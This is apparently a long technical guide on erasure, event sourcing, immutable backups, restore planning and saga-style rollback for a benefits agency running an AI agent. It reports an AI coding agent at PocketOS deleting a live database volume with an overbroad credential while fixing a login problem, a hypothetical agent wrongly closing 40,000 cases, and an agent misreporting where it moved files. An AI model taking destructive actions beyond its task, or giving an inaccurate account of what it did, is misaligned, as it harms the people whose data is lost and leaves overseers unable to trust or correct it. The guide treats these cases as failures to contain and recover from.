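Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand erasure on several grounds, for instance when an organization no longer needs their data or has processed it unlawfully. Public bodies have wide exceptions for data they need to meet a legal obligation, carry out an official task or defend a legal claim, so a claimant usually cannot have a current benefit file erased. She has a much stronger case if the agent copied a medical letter into the wrong person's file and the agency has no lawful reason to keep that copy. The agency must then erase the copy without undue delay. Marking it as deleted is not enough, because anyone who can read the table can still read the letter.

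Backups make erasure difficult because removing one person's data from hundreds of protected copies may be impossible. If the software encrypts each case with its own key and stores the keys separately, an agency can erase a case by destroying its key. Every copy of the case then becomes unreadable at once, including copies in backups that nobody can alter.

Destroying an encryption key erases a case only if the software encrypted the case before copying it and no copy of the key survives. Readable versions of the same information in a search index, a spreadsheet or a printed letter remain. If one key covers the whole database, the agency cannot destroy it to erase just one person's data. Destroying the wrong key is as final as an unauthorized purge, so the agent should have no access to that function. Amazon's key management service waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key, so customers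 have time to cancel.

Recovery and erasure are compatible if the agency treats the recovery period as a brief exception with its own controls. Only a few records staff should be able to open hidden files, and the software should log each time they do. Each purge should leave an entry with an internal number, the schedule that authorized it, the date and the responsible official, but none of the file's contents. If staff restore a backup from before the purge after a disaster, the purged cases come back with it, and these entries show which ones to remove again.

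### One closed case, from closure to purge

Suppose the benefits agency's approved schedule requires it to destroy case files three years after closure. The agency uses a 30-day recovery period, gives each case its own key and keeps backups for 35 days.

| Date | What happens | Who can read the file |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | A caseworker closes the case and the three years begin | Caseworkers |
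| January 30, 2030 | The agent sets the deletion mark, 30 days before the three years end | Records staff |
| February 12, 2030 | The former claimant sues over an old deduction, and a lawyer places a litigation hold | Records staff and the agency's lawyers |
| March 1, 2030 | The purge job finds the hold, skips the case and logs the reason | Records staff and the agency's lawyers |
| October 15, 2031 | The lawsuit is over, the lawyer lifts the hold and a new 30-day period begins | Records staff |
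| November 14, 2031 | The purge job removes the rows, destroys the key and logs both steps | Nobody |
| December 19, 2031 | The last backup containing the encrypted case expires | Nobody |

The agent sets the mark early so that the recovery period and the retention period end on the same day unless there is a lawsuit. Records staff can still retrieve the file during the 30-day recovery period, but the agency should confirm with its records officer that this meets the duty to keep the file usable.

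The hold lasts more than 19 months beyond the original destruction date. Under federal rules, an agency needs written approval from the National Archives to keep a whole series or system of records for a year or more past that date, unless a court has ordered the agency to keep them or the agency has asked for a new schedule. A hold on one file probably does not need this approval, but a hold on all 40,000 of the agent's closures might.

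The purge job has to check for holds immediately before it removes each case. If it compiles its list at midnight and starts deleting at ten the next morning, it will miss a hold that a lawyer enters at nine.

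## Correcting records without erasing their history

Soft deletion preserves a deleted record, but many errors overwrite a value within a record instead, as when a wrongful closure replaces the monthly amount with zero.

Event sourcing preserves a record's history by storing every change as a permanent entry and computing the current state from those entries. Fowler (2005) explains in *Event Sourcing* that people sometimes want to know how an application reached its current state as well as what that state is. A tribunal hearing an appeal, for example, needs both the current record and the changes that led to it.

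### The log and the rule

Each entry, called an event, describes one thing that happened, such as "caseworker granted $1,500 a month". Events go into an append-only log, where people can add new events but can't change or remove old ones. The software works out the current state of a case by starting with an empty case and applying the events in order, following a fixed rule for each type of event. For example, a "granted" event sets the monthly amount and an "ended" event sets it to zero.

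In Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern*, the log is the system of record, and the software publishes each new event so that other programs can react. The case screen and the payment program can then each keep an ordinary table, built from the log, for quick lookups. If a fault damages one of these tables, the agency can delete and rebuild it.

A case that has been open for twenty years may have thousands of events. The software therefore saves a snapshot of the computed state from time to time, so that it can start from the latest snapshot and apply only the events that came later. It can also show a case as it stood on any past day by loading the last snapshot from before that day and replaying the later events up to that day.

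Bookkeepers have corrected records without erasing them for centuries. Tacnode's *What Is Event Sourcing?*, a database vendor's glossary entry, explains that double-entry books record transactions and that the balance is always calculated from them. A bookkeeper who has charged $1,500 to the wrong account adds a reversing entry for the same amount and then charges the right account, and all three entries stay in the books. Overwriting a row in a database table destroys the old value, the reason for the change and the order in which changes happened.

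### One wrongly ended benefit

For each event, a benefit record needs both the date a fact became true and the date the agency recorded it. These dates are often months apart because people report changes late and agencies discover errors late. Database designers call a record with both dates bitemporal.

In the case below, the agency pays a claimant on the first of each month. The agent ended her benefit because of someone else's travel record, so she did not receive her payments for April, May and June.

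| Event | Recorded | Takes effect | What happened | April entitlement as then known | Arrears owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 11, 2027 | February 1 | A caseworker grants $1,500 a month | $1,500 | $0 |
| 2 | March 18 | April 1 | The agent ends the benefit | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | May 5 | May 3 | The claimant changes her address | $0 | $0 |
| 4 | June 14 | April 1 | A caseworker cancels event 2 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
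| 5 | June 14 | June 14 | The agency orders a payment of $4,500 | $1,500 | $0 |

Event 4 is a compensating transaction, a recorded operation that cancels the business effect of an earlier completed one. Like a bookkeeper's reversing entry, it leaves the agent's mistake in the log along with the correction.

To find a month's entitlement as the agency knew it on a given day, the software takes the events recorded by that day and drops any that another of them cancels. It then applies the latest remaining decision that had taken effect by the first of the month. For April as known on April 1, that decision is event 2, so the entitlement is $0. By June 14 the caseworker has canceled event 2, so event 1 applies and the entitlement for April is $1,500.

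The arrears are the total entitlement for the months so far, as now known, minus what the agency has already paid, or ordered to be paid, for those months. On June 14 that is 3 × $1,500 − $0 = $4,500. Once event 5 is in the log, the same calculation gives zero, so a second run of the arrears program does not pay her again.

A correction needs both the recording date and the effective date. If the log holds only recording dates, the benefit appears to resume on June 14, and the payment program starts again in July without paying for the three missed months. If the table holds only effective dates and a clerk overwrites the closure, the claimant appears to have been entitled all along. The arrears are then calculated correctly, but nobody can see why the agency stopped paying or what it knew at the time.

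A record can also be corrected more than once. If the agency learned on June 28 that the claimant had taken a part-time job, which reduced her entitlement to $1,300 a month from May 1, her total entitlement for the three months would be $4,100. The agency has paid $4,500, so the software would report an overpayment of $400. Whether the agency can or should recover that money is a separate question about payments.

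### When later changes depend on the error

Canceling event 2 doesn't change the new address, because the two changes are unrelated. Restoring the whole case from a March copy would have erased the address, much as restoring a saved file erased a colleague's edits in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

Other changes are harder to separate. On May 20, say, a program raised every open benefit by 2 percent from July. It skipped this claimant because her case was closed, so her log has no event for the increase. Canceling the closure does not create one, so her July payment will not include the increase. The agency has to run the increase again for her, and to do that it has to know that the program checked whether her case was open.

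A caseworker may also have given her a $600 emergency grant in May because she had no income. The arrears replace that income after the fact. Whether the agency should now deduct the grant is a question of law and judgement, which the software can only bring to somebody's attention.

Computer scientists have worked on this problem for over twenty years, mainly to help administrators recover from attacks and their own mistakes. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an email server that an operator could rewind, repair and replay. The operator returns the whole machine to a saved state from before the mistake, fixes the cause, and then has the software repeat everything users have done since. A program in front of the server records each request before the server processes it, so the log contains what users asked for, such as "delete this message", and none of the faulty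 server's results.

Replay can change things that people have already seen. Brown and Patterson's software compares a fingerprint of what each user originally saw with the replayed version, and puts an explanation in the user's mailbox if something visible has changed or disappeared. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, the software can cancel the deletion and let the user decide again. A benefits agency could similarly send the emergency grant back to the caseworker with the corrected facts.

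Rewinding everything suits errors that staff notice quickly. In the test, the software replayed requests at 1.3 times their peak arrival rate. At that speed, a system that was equally busy around the clock would need more than two months to replay three months of work. The test software spent most of its time opening a new connection for each request, so a better program on modern hardware should be much faster, but replay time would still grow with the amount of work done since the error.

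### Repeating only the affected work

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues, describes Retro, a system that reduces how much must be rerun to undo an action. During normal operation, Retro records which files each program reads and writes. To undo an action, it restores the files that the action changed and finds later actions that used them. It reruns those only if their inputs are now different. After an intruder changed a password, comparing inputs in this way reduced the number of running programs that needed repair from 430 to 1.

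In another test, an intruder altered some database records and a legitimate user later ran a script that updated others. Retro restored the older database and re-ran the script, which kept the user's changes. But re-running work can cause new errors. When Retro removed an intruder's account, repeating a later registration would have given an innocent user a different ID number, because the number depended on which accounts existed. Kim and colleagues made the software try the original number first. An agency that replays registrations would have to keep the case numbers already printed on claimants' letters.

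*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) extended the method to websites with a system called WARP. WARP keeps old versions of each database row, so it can repair some rows while other people continue to use the site. In one test, a wiki administrator gave a user access by mistake, and she edited pages she should not have been able to edit. WARP revoked her access, undid her edits and kept everyone else's work.

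WARP saves little time when an error affects everything. After two attacks, it had to re-run every page visit, which took nine to ten times as long as the original work. The agent's 40,000 closures affect only 4 percent of the caseload, so selective repair looks promising. Selective repair would work less well if every case depended on a shared figure, such as a budget total that the closures had changed.

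Retro and WARP run application programs again, which takes longer than repeating the commands in a database's own log. *Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) explains why repeating those commands is not enough. Suppose a bank account holds $1,000, a thief transfers out $600, and the owner then transfers $100 to a friend. The bank's program reads a balance of $400, subtracts $100 and sends the database a command to set the balance to $300. If someone removes the theft and repeats the owner's recorded command, the balance still ends up at $300, although it should be $900. The program did the subtraction outside the database, so the database log contains only the outdated result.

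An agency can reduce this problem by recording a caseworker's decision to cut a benefit by $200 as "reduce the benefit by $200" instead of "set the benefit to $1,300." Ultraverse requires developers to write the application's request handling in a special template, so that all its calculations happen where the database can track them. This is a reasonable requirement for a new system, but adapting an existing one takes a lot of work. Ko and colleagues also warn that hand-written compensating transactions become harder to get right as a system grows, because developers lose track of what depends on what.

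A repair also depends on finding every change the faulty action made. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ancora*, trace database changes back to a single web request even when many users share the same connections. During one busy minute with 30 simulated users, their software picked out the 2 harmful database writes among 5,398. An earlier tool based on machine learning also flagged 13 legitimate writes. An agency should find it easier to trace its own agent's changes, because the harness can number every tool call and record that number in each event the call causes.

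| System | What the test recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Email undo, Brown and Patterson | Half an hour of peak traffic for 10,000 simulated users, with 590 seconds to rewind | 0.45 GB of log a day per 1,000 users |
| Retro, Kim and colleagues | Ten scenarios: six without human input, two after a confirmation, two with steps a person had to redo | 35 to 127 percent more running time and 4 to 150 GB of log a day |
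| WARP, Chandra and colleagues | The administrator's mistake among 5,000 users, in 42 seconds, by re-running 11 of 50,000 page visits | 24 to 27 percent fewer page visits per second and 2 to 3.2 GB a day |
| Ultraverse, Ko and colleagues | Past database changes, 10.5 to 693.3 times faster than a full rollback and replay | Request handling written in a template |
| Ancora, Peng and colleagues | 20 attacks on 10 web applications, with 99.9 percent accuracy | Responses up to 19.8 percent slower and an average of 580 KiB stored per request |

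At Ancora's average storage per request, a million requests a day would take up nearly 600 GB. Ancora restores a clean copy of the database and repeats the legitimate commands from the database's log. Its accuracy figure measures only whether the software kept exactly the right set of operations, so a command like the bank's "set the balance to $300" would count as correctly recovered even though the amount is wrong.

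None of these experiments involved benefit records or AI agents, and agents make replay less predictable. An ordinary program usually gives the same result for the same input, but an AI model may not. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that with unpredictable software, WARP produces one of several possible repaired states and may change unrelated things. An agency should therefore reuse the agent's recorded decision if the facts are unchanged, and have a person review the case if the correction has changed them.

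### Errors that other offices have copied

If the school meals office removed the claimant's children from its list in April, correcting her benefit in June does not put them back.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) presents Aire, a system that passes corrections between services. Each service numbers the requests and replies it exchanges with the others. When a service detects that an earlier message was wrong, it sends a correction that refers to that message's number, and the recipient repairs its own data. A correction can replace a message, cancel it, or add one that should have been sent. The claimant who missed the 2 percent increase would need an added message if another office ran the increase program.

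In the main test, a mistaken setting on a login service let an intruder post on a discussion forum, which copied part of the post to a code-sharing site. After an administrator canceled the setting, the forum re-ran 105 of its 2,196 requests in 84 seconds and removed the post. It had already emailed a daily summary containing the post, so Aire sent the forum's administrator a notice with the corrected contents. When the researchers repeated the test with the code-sharing site offline, the other two services repaired themselves immediately, and the correction to the code-sharing site was delayed until it came back online.

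Aire can repair only services that also run Aire, and each service has to decide whose corrections to accept, since someone could easily change a person's record with a forged correction. Few agencies can expect their partners to do all this, but an agency can still number the entries in the files it sends out and cite those numbers in its corrections. The school meals office can then find the decisions it based on the April closure.

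### What a replay can get wrong

Replaying a log must not repeat its effects outside the agency. If the rule for event 5 sends money whenever the software reads that event, rebuilding a damaged table will pay the claimant another $4,500. Designers keep the rules that compute a case's state separate from the programs that send letters and payments, and disconnect those programs during a replay. Each payment order should also have a unique number so that the payment system can reject duplicates. If the replay shows that somebody is owed more, the agency can add a new payment event after a person has checked the result.

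Old events must stay readable for as long as the agency may need them. An agency might record the size of a household as a number in 2027 and switch to a list of its members in 2030. Its software must then read both forms, because converting the old events would mean rewriting the log. Brown and Patterson's undo system for email has a similar limit. An operator can replace the whole mail program during a repair, but replay works only if the format of users' requests has not changed.

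Benefit rules change too. If the software applies the 2030 formula to events from 2027, it will change what people were owed in 2027. The software should therefore record which version of the rules was used for each decision, and the agency has to keep the old versions working. This can be a lot of work for a benefit whose formula changes every year.

A complete log can still lead to a wrong decision if it contains a false fact. The travel record in the example belonged to another person, and if the log lists it as the claimant's, every replay will end her benefit again. Replay can correct errors in how the software processed the facts, but a false fact stays in force until somebody adds an event that corrects it. An agency should therefore be careful about presenting a complete log as proof that a decision was right.

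Keeping every event also makes erasure harder. Destroying a case's encryption key works for the log as well as for backups. arc42's *event sourcing*, an entry in a guide to software quality, suggests a drill to confirm that nobody can then recover the personal data from the log, the snapshots or the tables built from them.

### When an audit table is enough

Event sourcing adds a lot of complexity for a record that rarely affects anyone's rights. According to arc42, a plain audit log is cheaper when an agency keeps the history only for compliance and never computes the current state from it. The main table holds the latest values, and a second table records each change with the old and new values, time, account and reason. This is enough for a list of office phone numbers or a permit holder's contact details. If the agent changes a phone number by mistake, a clerk can look up the old one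 and enter it again.

The agency can also have the database copy its changes into a log automatically, which is a common way to add history to an existing system. Such a log shows that a field went from 1,500 to 0, but as arc42 notes, it doesn't capture the intent behind the change. The claimant might have died or found a job, or the agent might have misread a file.

For entitlements, household members and eligibility decisions, the agency needs more than an audit table, because corrections to these records reach back several months and affect other decisions. It may not need full event sourcing, since a table that keeps every version of a row, with the date the fact became true and the date the row changed, can answer most of the same questions. Many databases can store old versions automatically, but they usually track only when the row changed, so designers have to add the date the fact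 became true. A buyer can test either design by asking the vendor to correct a dummy case and then show its April entitlement both as the agency knew it on April 1 and as it knows it today.

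## Keeping backups that no single administrator can erase

Even a complete history of every case is stored in database tables that anyone with an administrator's password can delete. Restoring them then depends on a backup, a separate copy of the data from an earlier time.

### Why a replica is not a backup

Replicas copy every change from the main database, usually within seconds, so if an agent deletes the case table, the replicas delete it too. A backup made before the deletion still contains the table, because later changes to the live database do not reach it.

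Maintaining the replicas can cause damage. In January 2023, contractors for the Federal Aviation Administration accidentally deleted files while fixing the synchronization between a live database and its backup, according to *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records*, the National Archives' list of record-loss cases. The deletion led the agency to halt departures, which disrupted more than 11,000 flights.

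### How write-once storage works

An immutable backup is a copy that nobody, administrators included, can alter or delete until a set date. The backup program attaches this retention date when it saves a file, and the storage software refuses any request to delete or overwrite the file before that date. Administrators can only change the date to a later one.

Some products sold as immutable also have a weaker setting. Amazon's storage service has a "governance" mode, in which users with a special permission can remove the lock on a backup, and a "compliance" mode, in which even the account's owner cannot. Governance mode prevents accidents, but an intruder who takes over an account with that permission can remove the lock. A buyer can test the lock by asking the most powerful administrator to delete a dummy backup.

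Closing the Amazon account eventually deletes the locked files, even in compliance mode. The backups should therefore be in a separate account, and nobody who runs the live database should hold its credentials. That account can fetch the data from the live database with a read-only password, so a person or agent in full control of the live system cannot access the copies. The agency can also require a second person to approve changes to the backup account.

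The lock depends on the storage device's clock. If an agency runs its own storage and an administrator can set the clock forward by a year, every lock of less than a year may expire at once. The device needs a clock that administrators cannot change.

Encryption keys need the same protection, since encrypted backups are useless without them. But while a locked copy of a case's key exists, the agency cannot erase the case by destroying the key. The agency could lock copies of these keys for 35 days and count a case as erased only when the last copy expires. It then could not reverse a mistaken key deletion discovered on day 45, even if it still had the encrypted data.

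An offline copy, on tapes or disks that staff disconnect after each backup, also protects against stolen passwords and faults in the storage service. It should be kept in another building. On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, and more than 600 government systems went down. The fire destroyed G-Drive, a shared drive holding 858 terabytes of work files from about 125,000 civil servants. The interior ministry said most systems at the center had copies elsewhere, but G-Drive's design did not allow an external backup. Final, approved documents were still available in a separate system. The personnel ministry suffered most, because it had told its staff to keep all their work on the drive.

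### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, a login problem stopped a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that was working in the company's test environment. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. He wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. After the data was recovered, Railway gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab.

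| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the agent use? | One created to manage web addresses, found in an unrelated file | One with access to the whole account, found on the user's machine |
| Could PocketOS have created a narrower one? | No, every credential had full power | Yes, for a single workspace or project, but the setup process did not make this obvious |
| Where were the backups? | In the volume that the agent deleted | Railway also kept disaster backups offsite |
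| What did PocketOS get back? | A copy three months old | All its data |

According to the descriptions of the credential, PocketOS created it for one small job, but it worked for everything. The descriptions conflict on whether a narrower one was available. But none of the tokens Abdelwahab describes limits the kind of operation, so even a project token created for managing web addresses could probably have deleted a volume in that project.

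The later account of the recovery is correct, since Crane confirmed on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Until then, PocketOS had worked from the old copy while Crane helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The deletion had also made the backups look unavailable on the screen of Railway's customer. An agency planning for recovery should count only the backups that its staff can find and know how to restore.

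Railway now delays deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website. It also delays the deletion of backups. But the agent acted on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday, before most government offices reopen.

### The contractors dismissed in February 2025

The twin brothers who deleted US government databases in February 2025 worked as engineers for Opexus, whose software tracks freedom of information requests. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company disabled Sohaib Akhter's account at about 4:50 p.m., around the time it fired them both, but Muneeb Akhter could still log in. At 4:56 he blocked other users from one database and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases.

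Other accounts give different figures. After the trial, the Justice Department said the deletions took several hours. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated the breach, counted just over 30 databases, according to Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation.

Prosecutors charged both brothers with conspiring to commit computer fraud and destroy records. They also charged Muneeb with damaging a protected computer, stealing tax records, identity theft and wire fraud. Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms, which carry up to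 21 years in prison. The Justice Department first announced that he would be sentenced on September 9. The case page, last updated in July, gives no sentence for either brother and lists one sentencing hearing, on December 16, 2026, without naming the defendant.

Opexus had backups, and what each agency lost depended largely on how old the backups were and what the agency kept elsewhere. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, fared worst among four agencies whose reports the National Archives (NARA) has acknowledged. Its newest backup dated from Friday, February 14, and the deletion came on Tuesday, February 18, after a holiday weekend. GSA permanently lost everything entered in between, including requests, correspondence and final responses created on the 18th, according to NARA's letter to GSA (2025). It also lost the system's audit logs.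 The documents it had collected to answer requests survived in the systems they came from.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lost four requests. Its staff could recreate them from other records and their own knowledge because the board handles so few requests, according to Fischer (2025), the government's acting chief records officer. Claims Journal reported that the Export-Import Bank had told a requester that the outage affected every request from February 18 to March 18. But the bank's final report to the National Archives mentions tracking data for 12 requests (NARA, 2025). Opexus recovered most of that data, and the bank filled the gaps from its internal systems. The Internal Revenue Service reported no loss (Fischer, 2025).

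To recover GSA's missing four days, Opexus would have needed more frequent backups and a copy of the audit logs that its own administrators could not delete. Locking the February 14 backup would not have recovered those days.

### How much work a restore may lose

The recovery point is how much recent data a restore may lose. With a daily backup, an agency can lose up to 24 hours of work, plus the time the backup takes to reach locked storage. Suppose a backup captures the data at midnight and finishes copying at 3 a.m. If someone destroys the database at 2:59 a.m., the newest complete backup is the previous night's, so the agency loses almost 27 hours of work.

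An agency can reduce the loss by also sending the database's log of changes to locked storage every 15 minutes. To recover, staff load the midnight copy and reapply the logged changes up to the moment before the harmful command. If caseworkers enter 6,000 changes in an eight-hour day, the agency would have to re-enter about 190 of them at worst, instead of a whole day's work.

### How long the lock should last

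A lock has to last long enough for people to notice an error, investigate it and restore the data. Suppose an agent corrupts records on day 0 and staff find out on day 45. With a 30-day lock, and no copies kept beyond it, the oldest remaining backup is from day 15 and already contains the error. The benefits agency's 35 days of backups would reach back only to day 10, which is also too late.

If claimants may take 75 days to complain about an error and staff need another 15 to investigate and restore the records, the agency must keep a copy from before the error for 90 days afterward. It could keep daily copies for 35 days and weekly copies for 14 weeks. Thirteen weeks, or 91 days, would be too short because the last clean weekly copy may be almost seven days old when the error occurs, and therefore almost 97 days old by day 90. Staff should load the old copy into a separate database and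 retrieve only the damaged records.

### How long a restore takes, and in what order

The recovery time is how long the restore may take. Much of it is spent copying data. At 500 megabytes a second, copying a 20-terabyte database takes about 11 hours. Repeating the logged changes might add one hour and checking the result three more, for a total of about 15 hours.

Linked systems also have to wait for each other. Staff cannot open the case database until people can log in and the software can reach its encryption keys, and the payment system needs correct cases. The benefits agency's plan might look like this, with time counted from the decision to restore:

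| Order | System | Most data it may lose | Time for this step | Ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logins, clock and encryption keys | 15 minutes | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 | Case database | 15 minutes | 15 hours | 18 hours |
| 3 | Payment system | 15 minutes | 4 hours | 22 hours |
| 4 | Letters and files for other agencies | 24 hours | 2 hours | 24 hours |

Even if a payment vendor kept its promise of a four-hour recovery, the agency would still wait 22 hours before it could pay anyone. If the payment file has to leave at 10 a.m., the agency has until noon the day before to decide to restore.

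The restored systems must also have consistent records. When PocketOS restored its three-month-old copy, its newer customers were missing from its database while the payment company Stripe was still billing them. A benefits agency that restores its cases to midnight but its payment system to 9 a.m. may pay for some changes twice or not at all. Staff should therefore keep outgoing payments and letters switched off until they have compared the systems.

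### Testing a restore

Backup failures can go unnoticed for a long time. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the live database by mistake. Staff then found that the regular backups had been failing because the backup program was the wrong version for the database, and that the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab recovered from a copy that an employee happened to have made about six hours earlier.

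A sudden drop in the size of the nightly backup file is an early sign of trouble. Other faults appear only during a restore, such as a missing encryption key or an old copy that the current software cannot read. Federal security controls call for testing backups, but a test can mean anything from opening one file to rebuilding the whole system.

Checking a random sample of restored records takes little work, but it can miss extensive damage. If a share *p* of the records is damaged, the probability that a random sample of *n* records contains no damaged ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the backup was made after the agent wrongly closed 40,000 of a million cases, so *p* is 0.04. A reviewer who compares 59 restored cases with reliable evidence has a 9 percent chance of seeing no error. Even if all 59 are correct, the reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence only that less than about 5 percent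 of the cases are wrong, which could still affect nearly 50,000 people.

The software can check totals across the whole database instead. If the agency's books for that date show 1,000,000 open cases and $1.5 billion in monthly benefits, a restored copy with 960,000 cases and $1.44 billion is clearly wrong. The totals would stay the same if someone had swapped two bank accounts, so the agency needs the sample as well.

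Neither check shows whether the agency can meet its recovery time. To find out, staff have to rebuild the linked systems on empty machines, using only the backup account and its keys, and time the work. The agency should do this at least once before it lets an agent change live cases, and again after major software changes.

### What a restore can bring back

Locking a backup also preserves any bad data in it. If an intruder added a hidden program or a false bank account two weeks before the attack, the most recent backups contain it too. Staff should restore to machines with no outside connection, look for the earliest sign of tampering, and reinstall programs from a trusted source instead of the backup.

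Restoring a backup also restores old permissions. If Opexus had restored its login system to February 14 without further changes, the brothers' accounts would have worked again. Similarly, an agent restarted with its unfinished task list from before the error may close the same 40,000 cases again. The agency should first reapply recent dismissals and permission withdrawals, and keep the agent off until someone has corrected its instructions.

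Each full test also creates another readable copy of people's medical and bank details. The agency should restrict access to this copy and delete it after the test. If an operator mistakenly locks a backup for ten years instead of one, the agency may be left with personal data that it has no right to keep but cannot delete, so the storage system should reject retention dates beyond a fixed maximum.

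Storage costs depend on how the agency makes its copies. Ninety full copies of a 20-terabyte database take up 1,800 terabytes, which costs $36,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. If 1 percent of the data changes each day, one full copy plus 90 days of changes takes up 38 terabytes and costs $760 a month. But the daily changes are useless without the full copy, so it has to stay locked longer than they do, and damage to one day's file can make every later restore point unusable. Making a new full copy each month limits that risk and costs a few thousand dollars a month at most. At the same price, storing a second copy of South Korea's lost drive would have cost about $17,000 a month, plus the cost of equipment and staff to run it securely.

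## Running an agent's multi-step work so that it can be rolled back

If an agent lowers a claimant's benefit, notifies another office and then fails to update the payment, the agency wants to reverse the first two steps without undoing anyone else's work. Restoring a backup is a clumsy way to do this because it also erases unrelated changes made since the backup.

### Why one database transaction is not enough

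Databases solve a small version of this problem with transactions. A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the power fails while a clerk is moving $200 between two budget lines, both lines keep their original amounts. Until the transaction ends, the database usually locks the rows involved so that no other program can change them.

Locking a record for a few milliseconds causes no trouble, but a benefit review may wait three hours for an employer to confirm someone's wages. If the whole review runs as one transaction that keeps the claimant's record locked, she cannot change her address during that time. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) pointed out in *Sagas* that such long transactions hold on to database resources and significantly delay shorter, more common ones.

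An ordinary transaction also covers only one database. Some protocols extend it across several. Each system guarantees that it can make its change, then waits for a coordinator's signal to go ahead. If the coordinator crashes, the other systems may be left with locked rows. A bank or a printing company is unlikely to accept that risk for another organization's AI agent.

### The saga

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long task into short transactions, T1 to Tn, each of which releases its locks as soon as it finishes. Each step has a compensation, C1 to Cn, that offsets it, much as a canceling entry offsets an earlier one in a benefit record. They called this sequence a saga. Either every step finishes, or the software runs the compensations for the completed steps, starting with the latest.

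Suppose a claimant seems to have started a part-time job, and the agent reviews her case in five steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Marks the case as under review, so that caseworkers hold off on other income decisions | C1: remove the mark |
| T2 | Records the wages and lowers the monthly benefit from $1,500 to $1,300 | C2: cancel the decision, which restores $1,500 |
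| T3 | Sends the new income to the school meals office | C3: send a correction that cites the first message |
| T4 | Replaces the next payment order with one for $1,300 | C4: put back the order for $1,500 |
| T5 | Releases the notice to the mail room | None once the letter has left |

At step four, the payment system rejects the order because the tax number on the wage record belongs to somebody else. T4 has changed nothing, so the software runs only C3, C2 and C1, in that order. If C1 ran first, a caseworker could make a new income decision based on the $1,300 before C2 canceled it. T5 never starts, so the claimant gets no letter, which is why the designer put that step last.

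If the payment system is only down for maintenance, the agent should keep the first three steps and retry T4 later, since rolling back would be wasteful. If the system accepts the order but its reply gets lost, the software has to look up the order before deciding what to do, because rolling back also requires C4 if the payment change went through.

Sagas avoid long locks, but other people can see T2 and T3 before the task is finished, so the school meals office may already have acted on the wrong income when the correction arrives. Compensations can also fail, for example if that office's system is offline. The software then has to keep trying C3 and eventually hand it to a person, so each compensation must be safe to repeat.

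### What the software around the agent has to keep

Before each step, the harness saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's conversation, its plan and, where possible, the records the step will change. After the step, the harness adds an entry to a stack, a list from which software takes the newest item first. The entry records the tool used, its arguments, the old values and the compensation.

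The harness should fill in that entry from the system that made the change, not from the agent's account. In the file loss Vanlightly describes, the agent believed it had moved the files into a new folder. An undo list based on its account would have sent the repair program to a folder that never existed.

The harness can also stage changes by having the agent work on a private copy while everyone else sees the live record. Outgoing messages wait in an outbox, like the letters the benefits agency holds until 10 a.m. When the task ends, a program outside the agent makes the commit decision, either applying all the staged work or discarding it. With staging, nobody sees the $1,300 until the review is complete. But if a caseworker has edited the same case in the meantime, the program must detect the conflict and refer it to a person.

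Programmers call the unique number on each payment order an idempotency key. Outgoing messages need one too, so that the harness can safely resend anything that times out.

### Undoing a failed attempt and trying again

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the saga to groups of AI agents. The software stores each step's inputs, outputs and reasons outside the agents' memory, and a graph of which steps depend on which. In the paper's travel example, when a flight booking fails, the software cancels the hotel and train bookings that depend on it and replans only that part of the trip.

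The travel example illustrates the design, but the experiments involved no bookings. Chang and Geng had four models from 2024 and 2025 plan a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding reunion, then change the plans after a flight delay or a traffic accident. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport shortly after 1 p.m., although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original plan. An agent that loses track of completed steps can't be trusted to work out what to undo. Chang and Geng report better plans with their software, but give no recovery rate or overhead. OpenAI's o1 also got everybody to the wedding on time without the software.

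Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured what undo contributes. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud systems, such as a wrong port setting that stops users from posting messages. Its detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A third agent attempts a repair of at most 20 commands, and no other agent may change anything during the attempt. The software then compares severity scores from before and after the attempt. Each score is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines.

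If the score has not risen, the repair stays. If it has risen, or the whole system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands in the stack without making any judgements of its own. For example, if a bad repair pushes the score from 15 to 30, the undo agent brings it back to 15. STRATUS blocks commands it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can. When the agent tries to delete a file, for instance, STRATUS can move the file to a backup volume instead. As long as each undo is exact and nobody else makes changes, no attempt can leave the system worse off than when STRATUS found the fault.

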